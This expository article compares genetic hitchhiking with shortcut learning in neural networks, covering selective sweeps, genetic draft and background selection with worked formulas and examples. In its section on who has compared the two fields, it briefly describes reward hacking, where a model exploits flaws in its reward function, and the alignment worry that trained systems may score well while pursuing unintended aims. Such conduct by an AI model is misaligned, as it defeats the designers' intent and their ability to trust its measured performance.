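# Genetic hitchhiking and the learning of spurious features in gradient training

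## What is being compared

Genetic hitchhiking happens when an allele (one of the alternative versions of a DNA sequence at a given place on a chromosome) spreads because it sits close to another allele that natural selection favours. The hitchhiking allele may do nothing for the organism that carries it, or may even harm it slightly. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh named the effect in 1974.

Something that looks much like genetic hitchhiking happens when neural networks are trained. A network that learns to recognise one kind of object often comes to rely on something that merely appears with the object in the training pictures, and a language model rewarded for one behaviour can drift towards others that earn no reward. Writers who have compared the two fields disagree on whether these are cases of hitchhiking.

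### Two cases

Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, some time after weaning. Many Europeans keep it for life, a condition called lactase persistence, because one DNA letter about 14,000 letters away from the gene for the enzyme lactase has changed from C to T. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* cites laboratory studies indicating that this T allele acts directly on the lactase gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how active the gene is. Between 73% and 95% of chromosomes in the British Isles and Scandinavia carry the T allele, against 6% to 36% in eastern and southern Europe. *World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles* reports the usual explanation that selection favoured adults who could drink milk without falling ill.

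Many other variants became common along with it. Joslin, Durbin-Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of the Lactase Persistence Haplotype Block With Disease Risk*, examined the DNA of 407 unrelated Europeans and found 1,187 variants that tend to occur with the T allele. These variants lie in a block of 1.9 million letters on chromosome 2 that contains at least nine genes. The block also holds a relatively high load of harmful mutations, which the team took as a sign of hitchhiking. They found that the block had little effect on bone density, prostate cancer or coronary artery disease. This result covers only three conditions, so it does not prove any single variant neutral, but it fits the idea that many of these variants are common in Europe because they lie near the T allele.

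Some Europeans carry an A allele about 8,000 DNA letters from the site of the T allele. According to *Lactose Intolerance in Adults*, a study of Finnish families found the T allele 100% associated with lactase persistence and the A allele 97% associated with it. Someone who had only those two figures could easily have mistaken the A allele for a cause.

The usual example from machine learning is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grassland, detecting grass works as a way to find them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that label cows correctly in ordinary photographs but fail when the cow stands on a beach. A network may also label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

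The cow example has little evidence behind it. It comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Sara Beery and her co-authors ran three pictures through a commercial image-tagging service. Their measured result concerns camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically from a fixed spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier trained on pictures from some locations made errors on 19% of new pictures from those locations and on 41% of pictures from other locations. Light and viewing angle also change with location, so the background may not account for the whole gap.

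More recent classifiers make the same kind of mistake. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) includes a picture of a ski mask and the Alps, with no skis, that a model labelled "ski". In that paper, errors of this kind make up as much as 15% of the best models' mistakes on man-made objects.

### The terms from genetics

An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of its locus, or place on the chromosome, in a population. People carry two copies of most chromosomes, so the 20 Persians sampled in *The evolutionary genetics of lactase persistence in seven ethnic groups* had 40 copies of the locus near the lactase gene. Three of those copies were the T allele, a frequency of 7.5%. An allele that reaches 100% has gone to fixation.

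Fitness is the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to leave, and geneticists usually state it relative to a rival type. The selection coefficient s measures the difference. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps* estimates s = 0.025 for the T allele among Finns, which means carriers leave about 2.5% more offspring than non-carriers. The uncertainty is large (0.003 to 0.19), and an earlier estimate was 0.09 to 0.19. Even with an advantage of 2.5%, a rare allele doubles in frequency about every 28 generations.

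Two loci close together on a chromosome are linked, meaning that a parent tends to pass on the alleles at both together. Recombination weakens this link: when the body makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of a pair exchange segments, and an exchange between two loci separates alleles that were on the same chromosome. The recombination rate r is the probability per generation that this happens to a given pair of loci. It ranges from almost zero for close neighbours to one half for loci that are far apart. In humans the average is roughly one exchange per 100 million letters per generation, so r is about 1 in 12,000 for two loci 8,000 letters apart, like those of the T and A alleles.

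Linkage disequilibrium is a statistical association between alleles at different loci in a population. Suppose that allele a has frequency p_a and allele b has frequency p_b. If nothing associates them, the share of chromosomes that carry both, p_ab, should equal p_a × p_b. Joslin and colleagues measure the departure from this with

r² = (p_ab − p_a p_b)² / [p_a(1 − p_a) p_b(1 − p_b)],

which is 0 when the alleles are independent and 1 when each predicts the other perfectly. They counted a variant as part of the lactase block if its r² with the T allele was above 0.2. (Geneticists use the letter r for two unrelated things: the r in this formula is a correlation coefficient and has nothing to do with the recombination rate.) The Persian sample makes a simple worked case, because the T and A alleles there were in complete linkage disequilibrium. Both had a frequency of 7.5%, so if they had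 been independent, about 0.56% of chromosomes would have carried the two together, which is less than one chromosome in 40. In fact the same three chromosomes carried both, and r² comes out at 1.

Linkage, which concerns the positions of loci on a chromosome, is easily confused with linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of certain alleles to occur together in a population. Given enough generations, recombination wears away the association even between fairly close loci. When two populations have recently mixed, alleles on different chromosomes can be associated for a while.

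Two traits may also become more common together because of pleiotropy, in which one gene has several effects. Recombination can separate two linked alleles, but not two effects of the same allele.

### The terms from machine learning

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists in adjusting them. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction,

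θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this many times, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step. Backpropagation is the method for computing the gradient. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the network layer by layer with the chain rule of calculus, and a single backward pass yields the derivative for every parameter. Without it, one would have to nudge the parameters one at a time and run the network again after each nudge.

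A feature is a property of the input that a network can use, such as a patch of green or the outline of a cow. The training distribution is the population of possible examples, with their relative frequencies, from which the training set comes. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures from the same distribution. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes.

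At least three rules would have solved the training set: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the data favoured shape over the others. The outcome also depended on the type of network, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position in this way.

The core feature is the property that the designers want the network to use, here the shape. A spurious feature correlates with the training target but is not what the designers want the network to use, and a shortcut is a spurious feature that the trained network relies on. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), however, calls a correlated feature spurious only once the classifier has picked it up, so its spurious features are shortcuts. One of its examples is a classifier that answers "hummingbird" with high confidence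 when the picture contains a bird feeder and no bird. Relying on the feeder need not lower the score on a test set drawn from the training distribution, where feeders and hummingbirds go together, so the shortcut can go unnoticed until someone uses the classifier elsewhere.

### Who has compared them

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend, often treat evolution as a precedent for training. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, which gave them drives that served this end on the savanna but serve it less well now that people have contraception. Training might likewise produce systems that score well but pursue other aims. The comparison also has some mathematical basis, since training a network by making very small random changes to its parameters and selecting among the results is equivalent to gradient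 descent with added noise. However, the simplest proofs of this equivalence leave out recombination, so they do not settle anything about linkage.

One participant in an online discussion of the analogy between evolution and gradient descent listed genetic hitchhiking as a feature found "only in evolution", along with sex and junk DNA. For gradient descent, the commenter listed the continuity of a network's parameters and the ability to adjust all of them at once. The commenter wrote the list off the cuff, gave no argument for including hitchhiking, and thought that none of the differences damaged the basic analogy.

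Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take the opposite view. They study reinforcement learning, in which a language model samples outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function does not explicitly target it but it still becomes more or less common, because training shifts probability towards or away from outputs that show it. They distinguish this from reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the reward function. They report that an equation from evolutionary biology closely tracks changes in hitchhiking traits in small models.

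The paper's definition of hitchhiking is wider than the geneticist's. It requires an association between a trait and reward among the model's outputs, with no counterpart to the chromosome. Its animal examples are similarly loose. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. The cause could be linkage, but it could just as well be pleiotropy, and the paper does not say which.

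Their other animal example, the long-tailed widowbird, fits the comparison less well. They present the male's half-metre tail as accompanying fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails with glued-on feathers, and those males had more success in mating. A longer tail apparently helps a male leave offspring, in which case it is not a hitchhiker.

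The word already has two meanings, and the disagreement comes down to two questions. The first is whether spurious features act as hitchhikers. The A allele near the lactase gene and the grass behind the cow both almost always occur with the thing that matters. But a network that detects grass classifies more of its training pictures correctly, so the grass detector itself lowers the loss, whereas a hitchhiking allele adds nothing to fitness. "Spurious" also refers to what the designers wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution depends on who is judging, while an allele's neutrality does not depend on what anyone wanted.

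If gradient training has something like hitchhiking, it might be rarer than in evolution, because the gradient contains a separate signal for every parameter, while natural selection acts on whole organisms, with all their genes together. Or it might be a different phenomenon, because a network has no chromosomes. Two traits in a network can't be linked by their closeness on a strand of DNA, and something other than recombination has to separate them.

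## How a favoured allele carries its neighbours along

A mutation that raises fitness first appears on a single copy of a chromosome. Descendants who inherit the mutation also inherit many of the alleles that copy has at other loci. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how common the neighbouring alleles become before recombination separates them from the mutation. Their paper usually gets credit for the word "hitch-hiking", but Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, traces it to Kojima and Schaffer's 1967 model of two linked mutations, both under selection.

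### One sweep from beginning to end

Suppose a population has N individuals, each with two copies of every chromosome, so there are 2N copies of each. At one locus, some copies have allele A and the rest have allele a, and neither affects fitness. A new mutation, B, appears nearby on a copy that happens to have a. Each copy of B gives its carrier a selective advantage of s.

Most mutations of this kind vanish within a few generations, because the first carrier may leave no children or may pass on the other chromosome of the pair. The chance that B survives this early period is roughly 2s, so with s = 0.01, about 49 in 50 such mutations disappear.

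If B does survive, its frequency p grows according to

dp/dt = s p(1 − p),

where t counts generations. Growth is exponential while B is rare and slows down as the chromosomes without B run out. With s = 0.01 and 2N = 20,000, B needs about 2,000 generations to go from one copy to all but one.

Suppose first that the two loci are so close that recombination never separates them. Every copy of B then sits beside a, so when B reaches fixation, a does too, and A disappears. Whether A or a fixes depends only on which of them happened to be on the chromosome where B arose.

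Recombination can keep A from being lost. If a person inherits a chromosome with B from one parent and a chromosome with A but not B from the other, an exchange between the two can produce an egg or sperm with A next to B. In someone with two copies of B, the same exchange usually makes no difference, because both copies have a next to B. Recombination therefore preserves A mainly while many chromosomes still lack B.

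### How much variation remains

The modern derivation runs backwards in time. Pick a chromosome at the end of the sweep, when all chromosomes have B, and trace the ancestry of its neutral locus back through the generations. In each generation the locus came from a chromosome without B with probability r(1 − p), the recombination rate times the chance that the partner chromosome lacked B. Adding this up over the whole sweep, and using the growth equation to replace dt with dp/[s p(1 − p)], gives

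∫ r(1 − p) dt = (r/s) ∫ dp/p = (r/s) ln(2N),

with p running from 1/(2N) to 1. The probability that the locus never left the company of B is then e^(−(r/s) ln(2N)), which equals (2N)^(−r/s).

Geneticists usually measure diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen chromosomes differ at a locus. Two chromosomes must be identical at the neutral locus, apart from new mutations, if neither ancestry left the company of B, because both then go back to the one chromosome on which B arose. This happens with probability (2N)^(−2r/s). If at least one of them left, the two go back to different chromosomes from before the sweep, and they differ as often as two chromosomes did then. The share of the original diversity that remains is therefore about

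1 − (2N)^(−2r/s).

The formula treats the two ancestries as independent and assumes that B grows smoothly from the first copy. But the mutations that survive tend to have spread unusually fast at first by chance, which shortens the sweep and gives recombination less time. Maynard Smith and Haigh thought that this made the true effect only slightly larger.

With s = 0.01 and 2N = 20,000, about 18% of the diversity remains at r = 0.0001 and about 86% at r = 0.001. On a human chromosome, these recombination rates correspond to average distances of about 10,000 and 100,000 letters. Half of the diversity remains about 35,000 letters away, so the sweep removes more than half of the diversity from a stretch of about 70,000 letters around B. Human chromosomes are roughly 50 to 250 million letters long, so this stretch is a small part of even the shortest one.

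Apart from population size, the effect of hitchhiking depends only on the ratio r/s, so an advantage ten times as large affects a stretch ten times as long. The block of 1.9 million letters around the lactase T allele is longer than expected from a sweep with s = 0.01. Its length fits the higher estimates of the allele's advantage better than the lower ones, although a low local recombination rate would also lengthen the block.

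The 1974 paper contains a simpler estimate. For a population with one copy of each chromosome, it gives the final frequency of A, as a share of its original frequency, as about (r/s) ln N. This is the sum derived above without the exponential. Maynard Smith and Haigh compared it with exact generation-by-generation calculations for various values of r, s and N, and found it good when less than a tenth of A's frequency remained but much too high when half did. The exponential form stays close to their exact figures throughout:

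| Estimate of 1974, (r/s) ln N | Exponential form, 1 − N^(−r/s) | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.067 to 0.070 |
| 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.128 to 0.134 |
| 0.276 | 0.241 | 0.238 to 0.251 |
| 0.691 | 0.499 | 0.482 to 0.513 |

When r is zero, the formula leaves no diversity at any distance. This is the situation in asexual organisms, where one successful mutation carries the rest of the genome with it. Bacterial geneticists had seen this by 1951, when neutral markers in their cultures suddenly changed in frequency as a favourable mutation spread. Many species have sex only occasionally. *Beyond recombination* modelled species in which the whole population has sex at the same time, at long intervals. It found that the formula works for them if r is multiplied by the share of generations in which sex occurs, but only when several sexual generations fall within the sweep. With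 fewer, a sweep can reduce diversity across the entire genome, including on other chromosomes. The study modelled only two chromosomes and a single sweep.

### Harmful neighbours

Suppose the chromosome on which B arises also has an allele that lowers fitness by a fraction d. If nothing separates the two alleles, selection acts on the chromosome's total effect, which is about s − d. As long as d is smaller than s, the chromosome spreads and the harmful allele goes to fixation. The harmful allele does slow the sweep: with s = 0.01 and d = 0.005, it takes about 4,000 generations instead of 2,000.

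Recombination affects the outcome more for a harmful neighbour than for a neutral one. Once an exchange produces a chromosome with B but without the harmful allele, this clean chromosome has an advantage of s, compared with s − d for the original, so it replaces the original. The harmful allele becomes permanent only if no clean chromosome is established in time.

A rough calculation shows how close the two loci must be. Exchanges produce clean chromosomes at a rate of 2N r p(1 − p) per generation. Each survives the early period with a probability of about twice its advantage over the population average, which is s − (s − d)p. Summed over the sweep, the expected number of clean versions that establish themselves is

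2N r (s + d)/(s − d).

With 2N = 20,000, s = 0.01 and d = 0.005, this comes to 60,000r. For a harmful allele 1,000 letters from B, the expected number of clean versions that succeed is 0.6, and the chance that none does is about 55%. At 10,000 letters the expected number is 6, and the chance drops to about 0.25%. A harmful allele at that distance would normally become common for a while and then decline.

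Maynard Smith and Haigh did a similar calculation for a neighbouring locus where weak selection tends to keep both alleles in the population. They found that the probability of a sweep eliminating one of the two hardly depends on s. A larger advantage shortens the sweep, which leaves less time for an exchange to rescue the other allele, but it also makes each rescued chromosome more likely to survive, and the two effects cancel. They checked the result with simulated populations of 200 chromosomes, in which the neighbouring alleles were neutral. The favoured mutation reached fixation in 380 runs, and the allele that had not been on its chromosome disappeared in 75 of them, against about 78 expected.

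### Sweeps that start from several copies

The calculations so far assume a hard sweep, in which every copy of the favoured allele descends from one chromosome present during the sweep. In a soft sweep, several copies spread together. This can happen because the allele was already on several chromosomes when the environment changed and made it useful, or because the same mutation occurred more than once in quick succession.

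Hitchhiking is weaker in a soft sweep because several copies of the favoured allele spread together, each with different neighbours. If five copies with unrelated backgrounds contribute equally, two chromosomes at the end of the sweep have a one in five chance of descending from the same copy. About 80% of the original diversity therefore remains even right next to the favoured allele, where a hard sweep leaves none. A neutral allele that was next to only one of the five copies rises to only about 20%.

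A harmful neighbour does worse than that, because the copy beside it competes with the other four. That copy's descendants grow at a rate of s − d while the others grow at s, so their share shrinks by a factor of about e^(−d) in each generation. With d = 0.005, less than 1% of the initial share remains after 1,000 generations, even without recombination.

However, copies present before the sweep may not have independent backgrounds. If they all descend from one fairly recent mutation, they share the alleles closest to it, and the sweep carries those along much as a hard sweep would. Soft sweeps are harder to detect because they remove less variation, and geneticists disagree about how common they are.

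### Genetic draft

Chance determines whether a sweep fixes or eliminates a neutral allele. Suppose that *a* has frequency x when a favourable mutation appears at a completely linked locus. The mutation arises on a chromosome carrying *a* with probability x. When the mutation spreads to the whole population, *a* is fixed if it was on that chromosome and lost otherwise. On average the frequency of *a* stays at x, although each completed sweep takes it to 0 or 1.

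Genetic drift, the chance variation in how many offspring individuals leave, also moves neutral alleles up and down without any average direction. It is weaker in larger populations, adding a variance of x(1 − x)/(2N) to the allele's frequency each generation. John Gillespie called the corresponding effect of repeated sweeps genetic draft. If completely linked sweeps occur near a locus at a rate of k per generation, each adds a variance of x(1 − x), so draft adds k x(1 − x) per generation. This is more than drift adds when k is greater than 1/(2N). Draft is therefore stronger if more than one such sweep occurs every 20,000 generations in a population with 20,000 chromosomes, or every 20 million generations in a population with 20 million.

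Draft differs from drift. An allele that is rising because of a sweep will probably keep rising until the sweep ends, whereas under drift, a rise in one generation doesn't help predict the change in the next.

Maynard Smith and Haigh developed their theory to explain why large populations have less variation than drift alone would predict. Protein surveys had found about the same amount of variation in species with very different population sizes. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated the half-life of neutral variants, the time for half of them to be lost or fixed, in populations where the fittest genotypes leave twice the average number of offspring and the favoured mutations have s = 0.01. For a population of one million, sweeps gave a half-life of 158,000 generations, against about one million for drift. For a population of 10,000, sweeps gave 75,000 generations and drift about 10,000, so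 drift removed variation faster.

These figures depend on how often favourable mutations reach fixation, which Maynard Smith and Haigh called the most uncertain part of their investigation. Ohta and Kimura soon argued that hitchhiking was generally unimportant. In their reply, *The hitch-hiking effect*, Maynard Smith and Haigh admitted that their conclusion would be wrong if selection was typically much weaker than in the weakest case they had considered.

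Later theory puts drift and draft in one formula. In the version in *The determinants of genetic diversity in butterflies*, if one ignores the effect of harmful mutations, expected diversity is

π = π₀ / (1 + 2NJν/r_c),

where π₀ is the diversity without selection (proportional to N), ν is the rate of sweeps per letter per generation, r_c is the recombination rate per letter, and J is about s/[2 ln(2Ns)], with s now the advantage of carrying two copies. As N grows, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and diversity levels off.

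If s = 0.01 and each generation has one recombination exchange per 100 million letters and one sweep per 100 billion letters, sweeps remove about 2% of the diversity in a population of 10,000 and half of it in a population of one million. A population of 100 million would have only about three times as much diversity as one of a million. The sweep rate is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that draft can leave populations of very different sizes with similar diversity.

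According to *Detecting positive selection in the genome*, researchers have observed all three patterns that the theory of recurrent sweeps predicts: lower diversity where recombination is rare, where sweeps are frequent, and around the sites that selection favours. The first pattern is weak evidence for draft, because selection against harmful mutations also reduces diversity there. Charlesworth also doubts that sweeps explain the results of the protein surveys that prompted the 1974 paper, because selection probably maintains many of the variants.

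### Separating drivers from passengers in yeast

Laboratory yeast allows a more direct test. Yeast kept from mating reproduces by division, with no exchange of DNA between cells, so every mutation in a cell is linked to every other. In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) sequenced 40 populations at 12 points over 1,000 generations. Fourteen populations had about a million cells and 26 had about 100,000. They found 1,020 mutations that reached a frequency of about 10% or more, and 253 of these reached fixation.

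Several mutations in unrelated genes tended to become common at the same time and stay together, in groups the team called cohorts. Several cohorts often competed within one population. As a result, many useful mutations went extinct because they had appeared in cells that were less fit overall than their rivals.

Synonymous mutations, which change the DNA without changing the protein it codes for, went to fixation almost as often as mutations that did change a protein, even though most of them should not affect fitness. The rates were 24% (26 of 107) and 26% (162 of 616). To find the likely drivers, the mutations that themselves raised fitness, the team looked for genes that had mutated in several populations. They found 24 genes with three or more mutations, while chance alone would have produced about two. In those 24 genes, 37% of the protein-changing mutations went to fixation.

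They also measured how fast each mutation rose in frequency when it first became detectable. This rate reflects both the mutation's own effect and the fitness of the cells in which it arose. Mutations that rose equally fast were equally likely to fix, whatever their type. A neutral mutation in a lineage with a 3% advantage was therefore as likely to fix as a mutation that gave a 3% advantage in an average lineage.

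In one population the team measured the effect of each mutation separately. By generation 545, mutations in the genes *ELO1* and *GAS1* had gone to fixation and a third, in *STE12*, was on its way, and the cells grew about 4.3% better than their ancestor. The researchers crossed three evolved clones with the ancestor, and recombination gave the 80 offspring different combinations of the three mutations. The *GAS1* and *STE12* mutations each raised fitness, while the *ELO1* mutation had no effect and had gone to fixation purely by hitchhiking.

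Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017), in *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, applied the same approach to 116 mutations from 11 populations. They crossed evolved yeast with its ancestor to obtain thousands of spores, each with a random combination of the mutations, and tracked each mutation's frequency in the mixed population by sequencing. Lang explained in *Large-scale study of adaptation in yeast* (2017), a news article from his university, that once the crosses have shuffled the mutations, a hitchhiker no longer rises in frequency, while a driver rises at a rate proportional to its effect.

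Nearly 80% of the mutations had no detectable effect on fitness, and fewer than 1% were harmful. Harmful mutations may still arise often, because the experiment included only mutations that had become reasonably common, and a harmful mutation makes its lineage less likely to become common.

Two of the results complicate the division into drivers and passengers. A third of the 31 cohorts had no identifiable driver, though some may have had drivers that were too weak to detect or were types of mutation that the sequencing missed. In another cohort, mutations in the genes *HSL7* and *KEL1* had little effect separately but raised fitness together, so testing each mutation alone would have classed both as passengers.

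Sequencing evolved yeast without such crosses leaves open which mutations helped. In *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) stress that a mutation's presence in a successful lineage does not prove that it was beneficial. They deleted or added copies of nearly every yeast gene, one at a time, and compared the resulting strains under three kinds of nutrient shortage. Most of the changes were neutral or harmful, and about 500 raised fitness.

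Yeast populations that reproduce sexually as they evolve adapt faster than asexual ones, because sex lets selection separate useful mutations from the harmful ones they arose with.

### Harmful alleles near human sweeps

Researchers cannot cross humans in this way, so the human evidence comes from patterns in present-day DNA. *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome* (Chun and Fay, 2011) compared protein-changing variants in regions that showed signs of recent hitchhiking to those in the rest of the genome. The regions with signs of hitchhiking had fewer neutral variants but a similar number of probably harmful ones.

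A sweep should remove most rare variants, both harmful and neutral, from the region around it. Selection usually keeps harmful alleles rare, but a sweep can make a few of them common enough that researchers are likely to find them. That would explain why the number of harmful variants held up while the number of neutral variants fell. However, the comparison cannot show that any particular harmful allele hitchhiked, and other processes can also keep harmful alleles common, such as selection that favours people with two different alleles at a locus.

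One possible example involves Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. In *Deleterious drag as a side effect of adaptation*, Khan describes a favoured variant that was next to an allele that raises the risk of Crohn's disease. On this account, the variant's benefit outweighed the harm from the risk allele, so both became more common.

Sweeps do not seem to have shaped the human genome as a whole, though. *Broad-scale variation in human genetic diversity levels is predicted by purifying selection* models how diversity varies along human chromosomes. Adding sweeps did not improve the fit of the model, which already included the loss of variation caused by harmful mutations. The estimated share of substitutions (new alleles that have gone to fixation) that left a detectable sweep was about zero. This does not rule out hitchhiking around alleles such as the T allele, because the test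 looked for completed sweeps and the T allele has not gone to fixation.

In fruit flies, the same kind of analysis does detect sweeps. Diversity is lower around substitutions that changed a protein than around synonymous ones, and *A Genomic Map of the Effects of Linked Selection in Drosophila* attributes almost all of this difference to sweeps. Some of these sweeps may have been soft or incomplete, since the model did not treat those types separately.

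## Background selection and linkage drag

Selection against harmful mutations removes neutral variation, just as selective sweeps do. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and the chromosomes that carry them gradually die out. A neutral allele on one of those chromosomes dies out as well, unless recombination first moves it to a chromosome without the harmful mutation.

*The Effect of Deleterious Mutations on Neutral Molecular Variation* (Charlesworth, Morgan and Charlesworth, 1993) called this effect background selection and calculated its size. *The Effects of Deleterious Mutations on Evolution at Linked Sites* (Charlesworth, 2012) traces the idea to the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1930 that only the best adapted types in an asexual population can become the ancestors of future generations. In such a population, a new mutation can therefore survive in the long run only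 if it arises in one of these types.

### Diversity without recombination

For a stretch of chromosome without recombination, the 1993 paper gives the share of neutral diversity that remains as

π/π₀ = exp(−U/(2hs)).

Here π is the diversity with background selection and π₀ the diversity without it. U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation in that stretch, counting both copies of the chromosome. The selection coefficient s is now the fraction of fitness that an individual loses by having two copies of a harmful mutation. The dominance coefficient h is the share of that loss that a single copy causes, so an individual with one copy loses a fraction hs of its fitness.

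The formula follows from a balance between mutation and selection. Each chromosome gains U/2 new harmful mutations per generation on average, and selection removes each existing one at a rate of hs per generation, so the average chromosome has U/(2hs) harmful mutations at equilibrium. If each mutation reduces fitness by the same fraction regardless of the others, the number per chromosome follows a Poisson distribution, and a share exp(−U/(2hs)) of chromosomes has none. In the long run, only these chromosomes have descendants, so the population has as much neutral diversity as a smaller one made up only of them.

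If U = 0.02, or one new harmful mutation for every 50 individuals, and hs = 0.02, chromosomes carry an average of 0.5 harmful mutations. About 61% of chromosomes carry none, and the same share of the diversity remains.

Charlesworth and colleagues tested the formula on simulated populations whose chromosomes had 1,024 loci open to harmful mutation, with neutral variants in the middle. In populations of 1,600 individuals with U = 0.1 and hs = 0.2, the formula and the simulation both gave 78%. With hs = 0.02, the formula gave 8% and the simulation 12%.

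The formula failed when selection was very weak. With U = 0.01 and hs = 0.002, it again gives 8% of diversity remaining, but the simulated population of 1,600 kept 98%. Chromosomes with a few such mutations were still fitter than average, and some drifted to high frequency before selection could eliminate them. A population of 6,400, where chance matters less, kept only 18%.

### Diversity with recombination

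Recombination lets a neutral allele escape from a bad neighbour. Hudson and Kaplan (1995), in *Deleterious Background Selection with Recombination*, derived the expected diversity for this case, and Nordborg, Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1996), in *The effect of recombination on background selection*, extended the result to mutations with different effects on fitness. For a neutral site in the middle of a region, it comes down to

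π/π₀ = exp(−U/(2hs + R)),

where R is the map length of the region, the average number of exchanges that occur within it per generation. Geneticists measure map length in Morgans or centimorgans (hundredths of a Morgan). At short distances, one centimorgan corresponds to a recombination rate r of 0.01.

The exponent is a sum over all the loci where harmful mutations can arise. A locus with a mutation rate of u per chromosome, at a recombination rate r from the neutral site, adds about u·hs/(hs + r)². Spreading the total rate of U/2 evenly over the region and adding up both sides gives

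2 × (U/2R) ∫ hs/(hs + r)² dr = U/(2hs + R),

with r running from 0 to R/2. In the example above, a map length of R = 0.04 changes the exponent from −0.5 to −0.25, and the remaining diversity rises from 61% to 78%.

Over long maps, R is much larger than 2hs and the formula becomes exp(−U/R), which does not depend on the strength of selection. Weakly harmful mutations are more common than strongly harmful ones, but they also last longer, so neutral alleles have more time to recombine away from them. Nordborg and colleagues describe the same trade-off for single loci. A weakly harmful mutation has a large effect on its close neighbours and almost none further away, while a strongly harmful one has a smaller effect that reaches further.

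*Background selection in recombining genomes and its consequences for the maintenance of variation in complex traits* (2026) gives a simpler description. A neutral allele behaves as though it were stuck in a block of chromosome about 2hs Morgans long, and recombination frees it from everything outside the block. If harmful mutations lower carriers' fitness by 1% (hs = 0.01), the block is about two centimorgans long.

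A site at the end of a chromosome has harmful mutations on only one side, so on a long genetic map its exponent is half that of a site in the middle.

Self-fertilisation makes recombination ineffective, because the two chromosomes of a pair become nearly identical and an exchange between them changes little. In the 1993 simulations, populations with five chromosomes and U = 0.5 kept 90% of their diversity when half of all offspring came from selfing, and 10% when all of them did. Background selection may partly explain why the monkeyflower *Mimulus micranthus*, which fertilises itself about 80% of the time, has about a quarter of the protein variation of its mainly outcrossing relative *Mimulus guttatus*. Selfing also reduces the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift), but by at most half.

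Background selection also affects alleles that are not neutral. According to *The effect of background selection against deleterious mutations on weakly selected linked variants*, background selection makes slightly harmful mutations more likely to reach fixation and useful ones less likely. The useful mutations often arise on chromosomes that selection is already removing.

### Recombination and diversity in fruit flies

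In 1992 David Begun and Charles Aquadro compared 20 gene regions of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and found that regions with less recombination had less diversity within the species. Later studies of many more genes confirmed the pattern.

A low mutation rate in regions with little recombination would produce the same correlation. But those regions should then also differ less between *D. melanogaster* and its close relatives, because mutation supplies the differences that build up between species. Hudson (1995), in *Explaining Low Levels of DNA Sequence Variation in Regions of the Drosophila Genome*, reports that they differ just as much as other regions. Something must therefore be removing variation within the species after mutation produces it.

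Begun and Aquadro suggested sweeps, and Hudson estimated how much of the pattern the other candidate, background selection, could explain. He treated the neutral site as completely linked to everything within four centimorgans on either side, as measured in females, and as unlinked to everything else. (Male fruit flies have no recombination, so the sex-averaged rate is half the female rate.) Around the gene *cta*, where recombination is rare, that stretch holds about 9% of the genome, and background selection should leave 11% of the diversity. Around *adh*, it holds about 4%, and 37% of the diversity should remain.

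The estimate of diversity was too high in some places. Near the tip of the X chromosome, background selection should have left about 70% of the diversity, but some populations had almost none. Background selection also failed to explain the lack of variation on the tiny fourth chromosome, which normally has no crossing over.

Charlesworth (1996), in *Background selection and patterns of genetic diversity in Drosophila melanogaster*, closed much of this gap by adding to the model transposable elements, which are pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. Each inserted copy lowers its carrier's fitness by only about 0.02%, too little to matter where recombination is frequent, but the many copies together have a large effect where recombination is rare. Background selection could then account for the low diversity near the tip of the X chromosome, on the fourth chromosome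 and near the middle of the large chromosomes, though some individual genes still did not fit.

LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection* describes another sign of sweeps in fruit flies, an excess of rare alleles in regions with little recombination. Sweeps should produce this excess, but simple models of strong background selection do not. The study that traced the dip in diversity around protein-changing substitutions to sweeps also estimated that selection at linked sites has removed 77% to 89% of the species' neutral diversity and that no part of the genome is free of its effects.

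### The human genome

Humans should lose much less diversity than fruit flies, because their chromosomes have much longer maps. Charlesworth applied the long-map formula to both species in his 2012 review. For one arm of a large fruit fly chromosome, U is about 0.2 and R is about 0.25, so a site in the middle keeps 45% of its diversity. For a typical human chromosome, U is about 0.09 and R is about 1.57, so a site in the middle keeps 94%.

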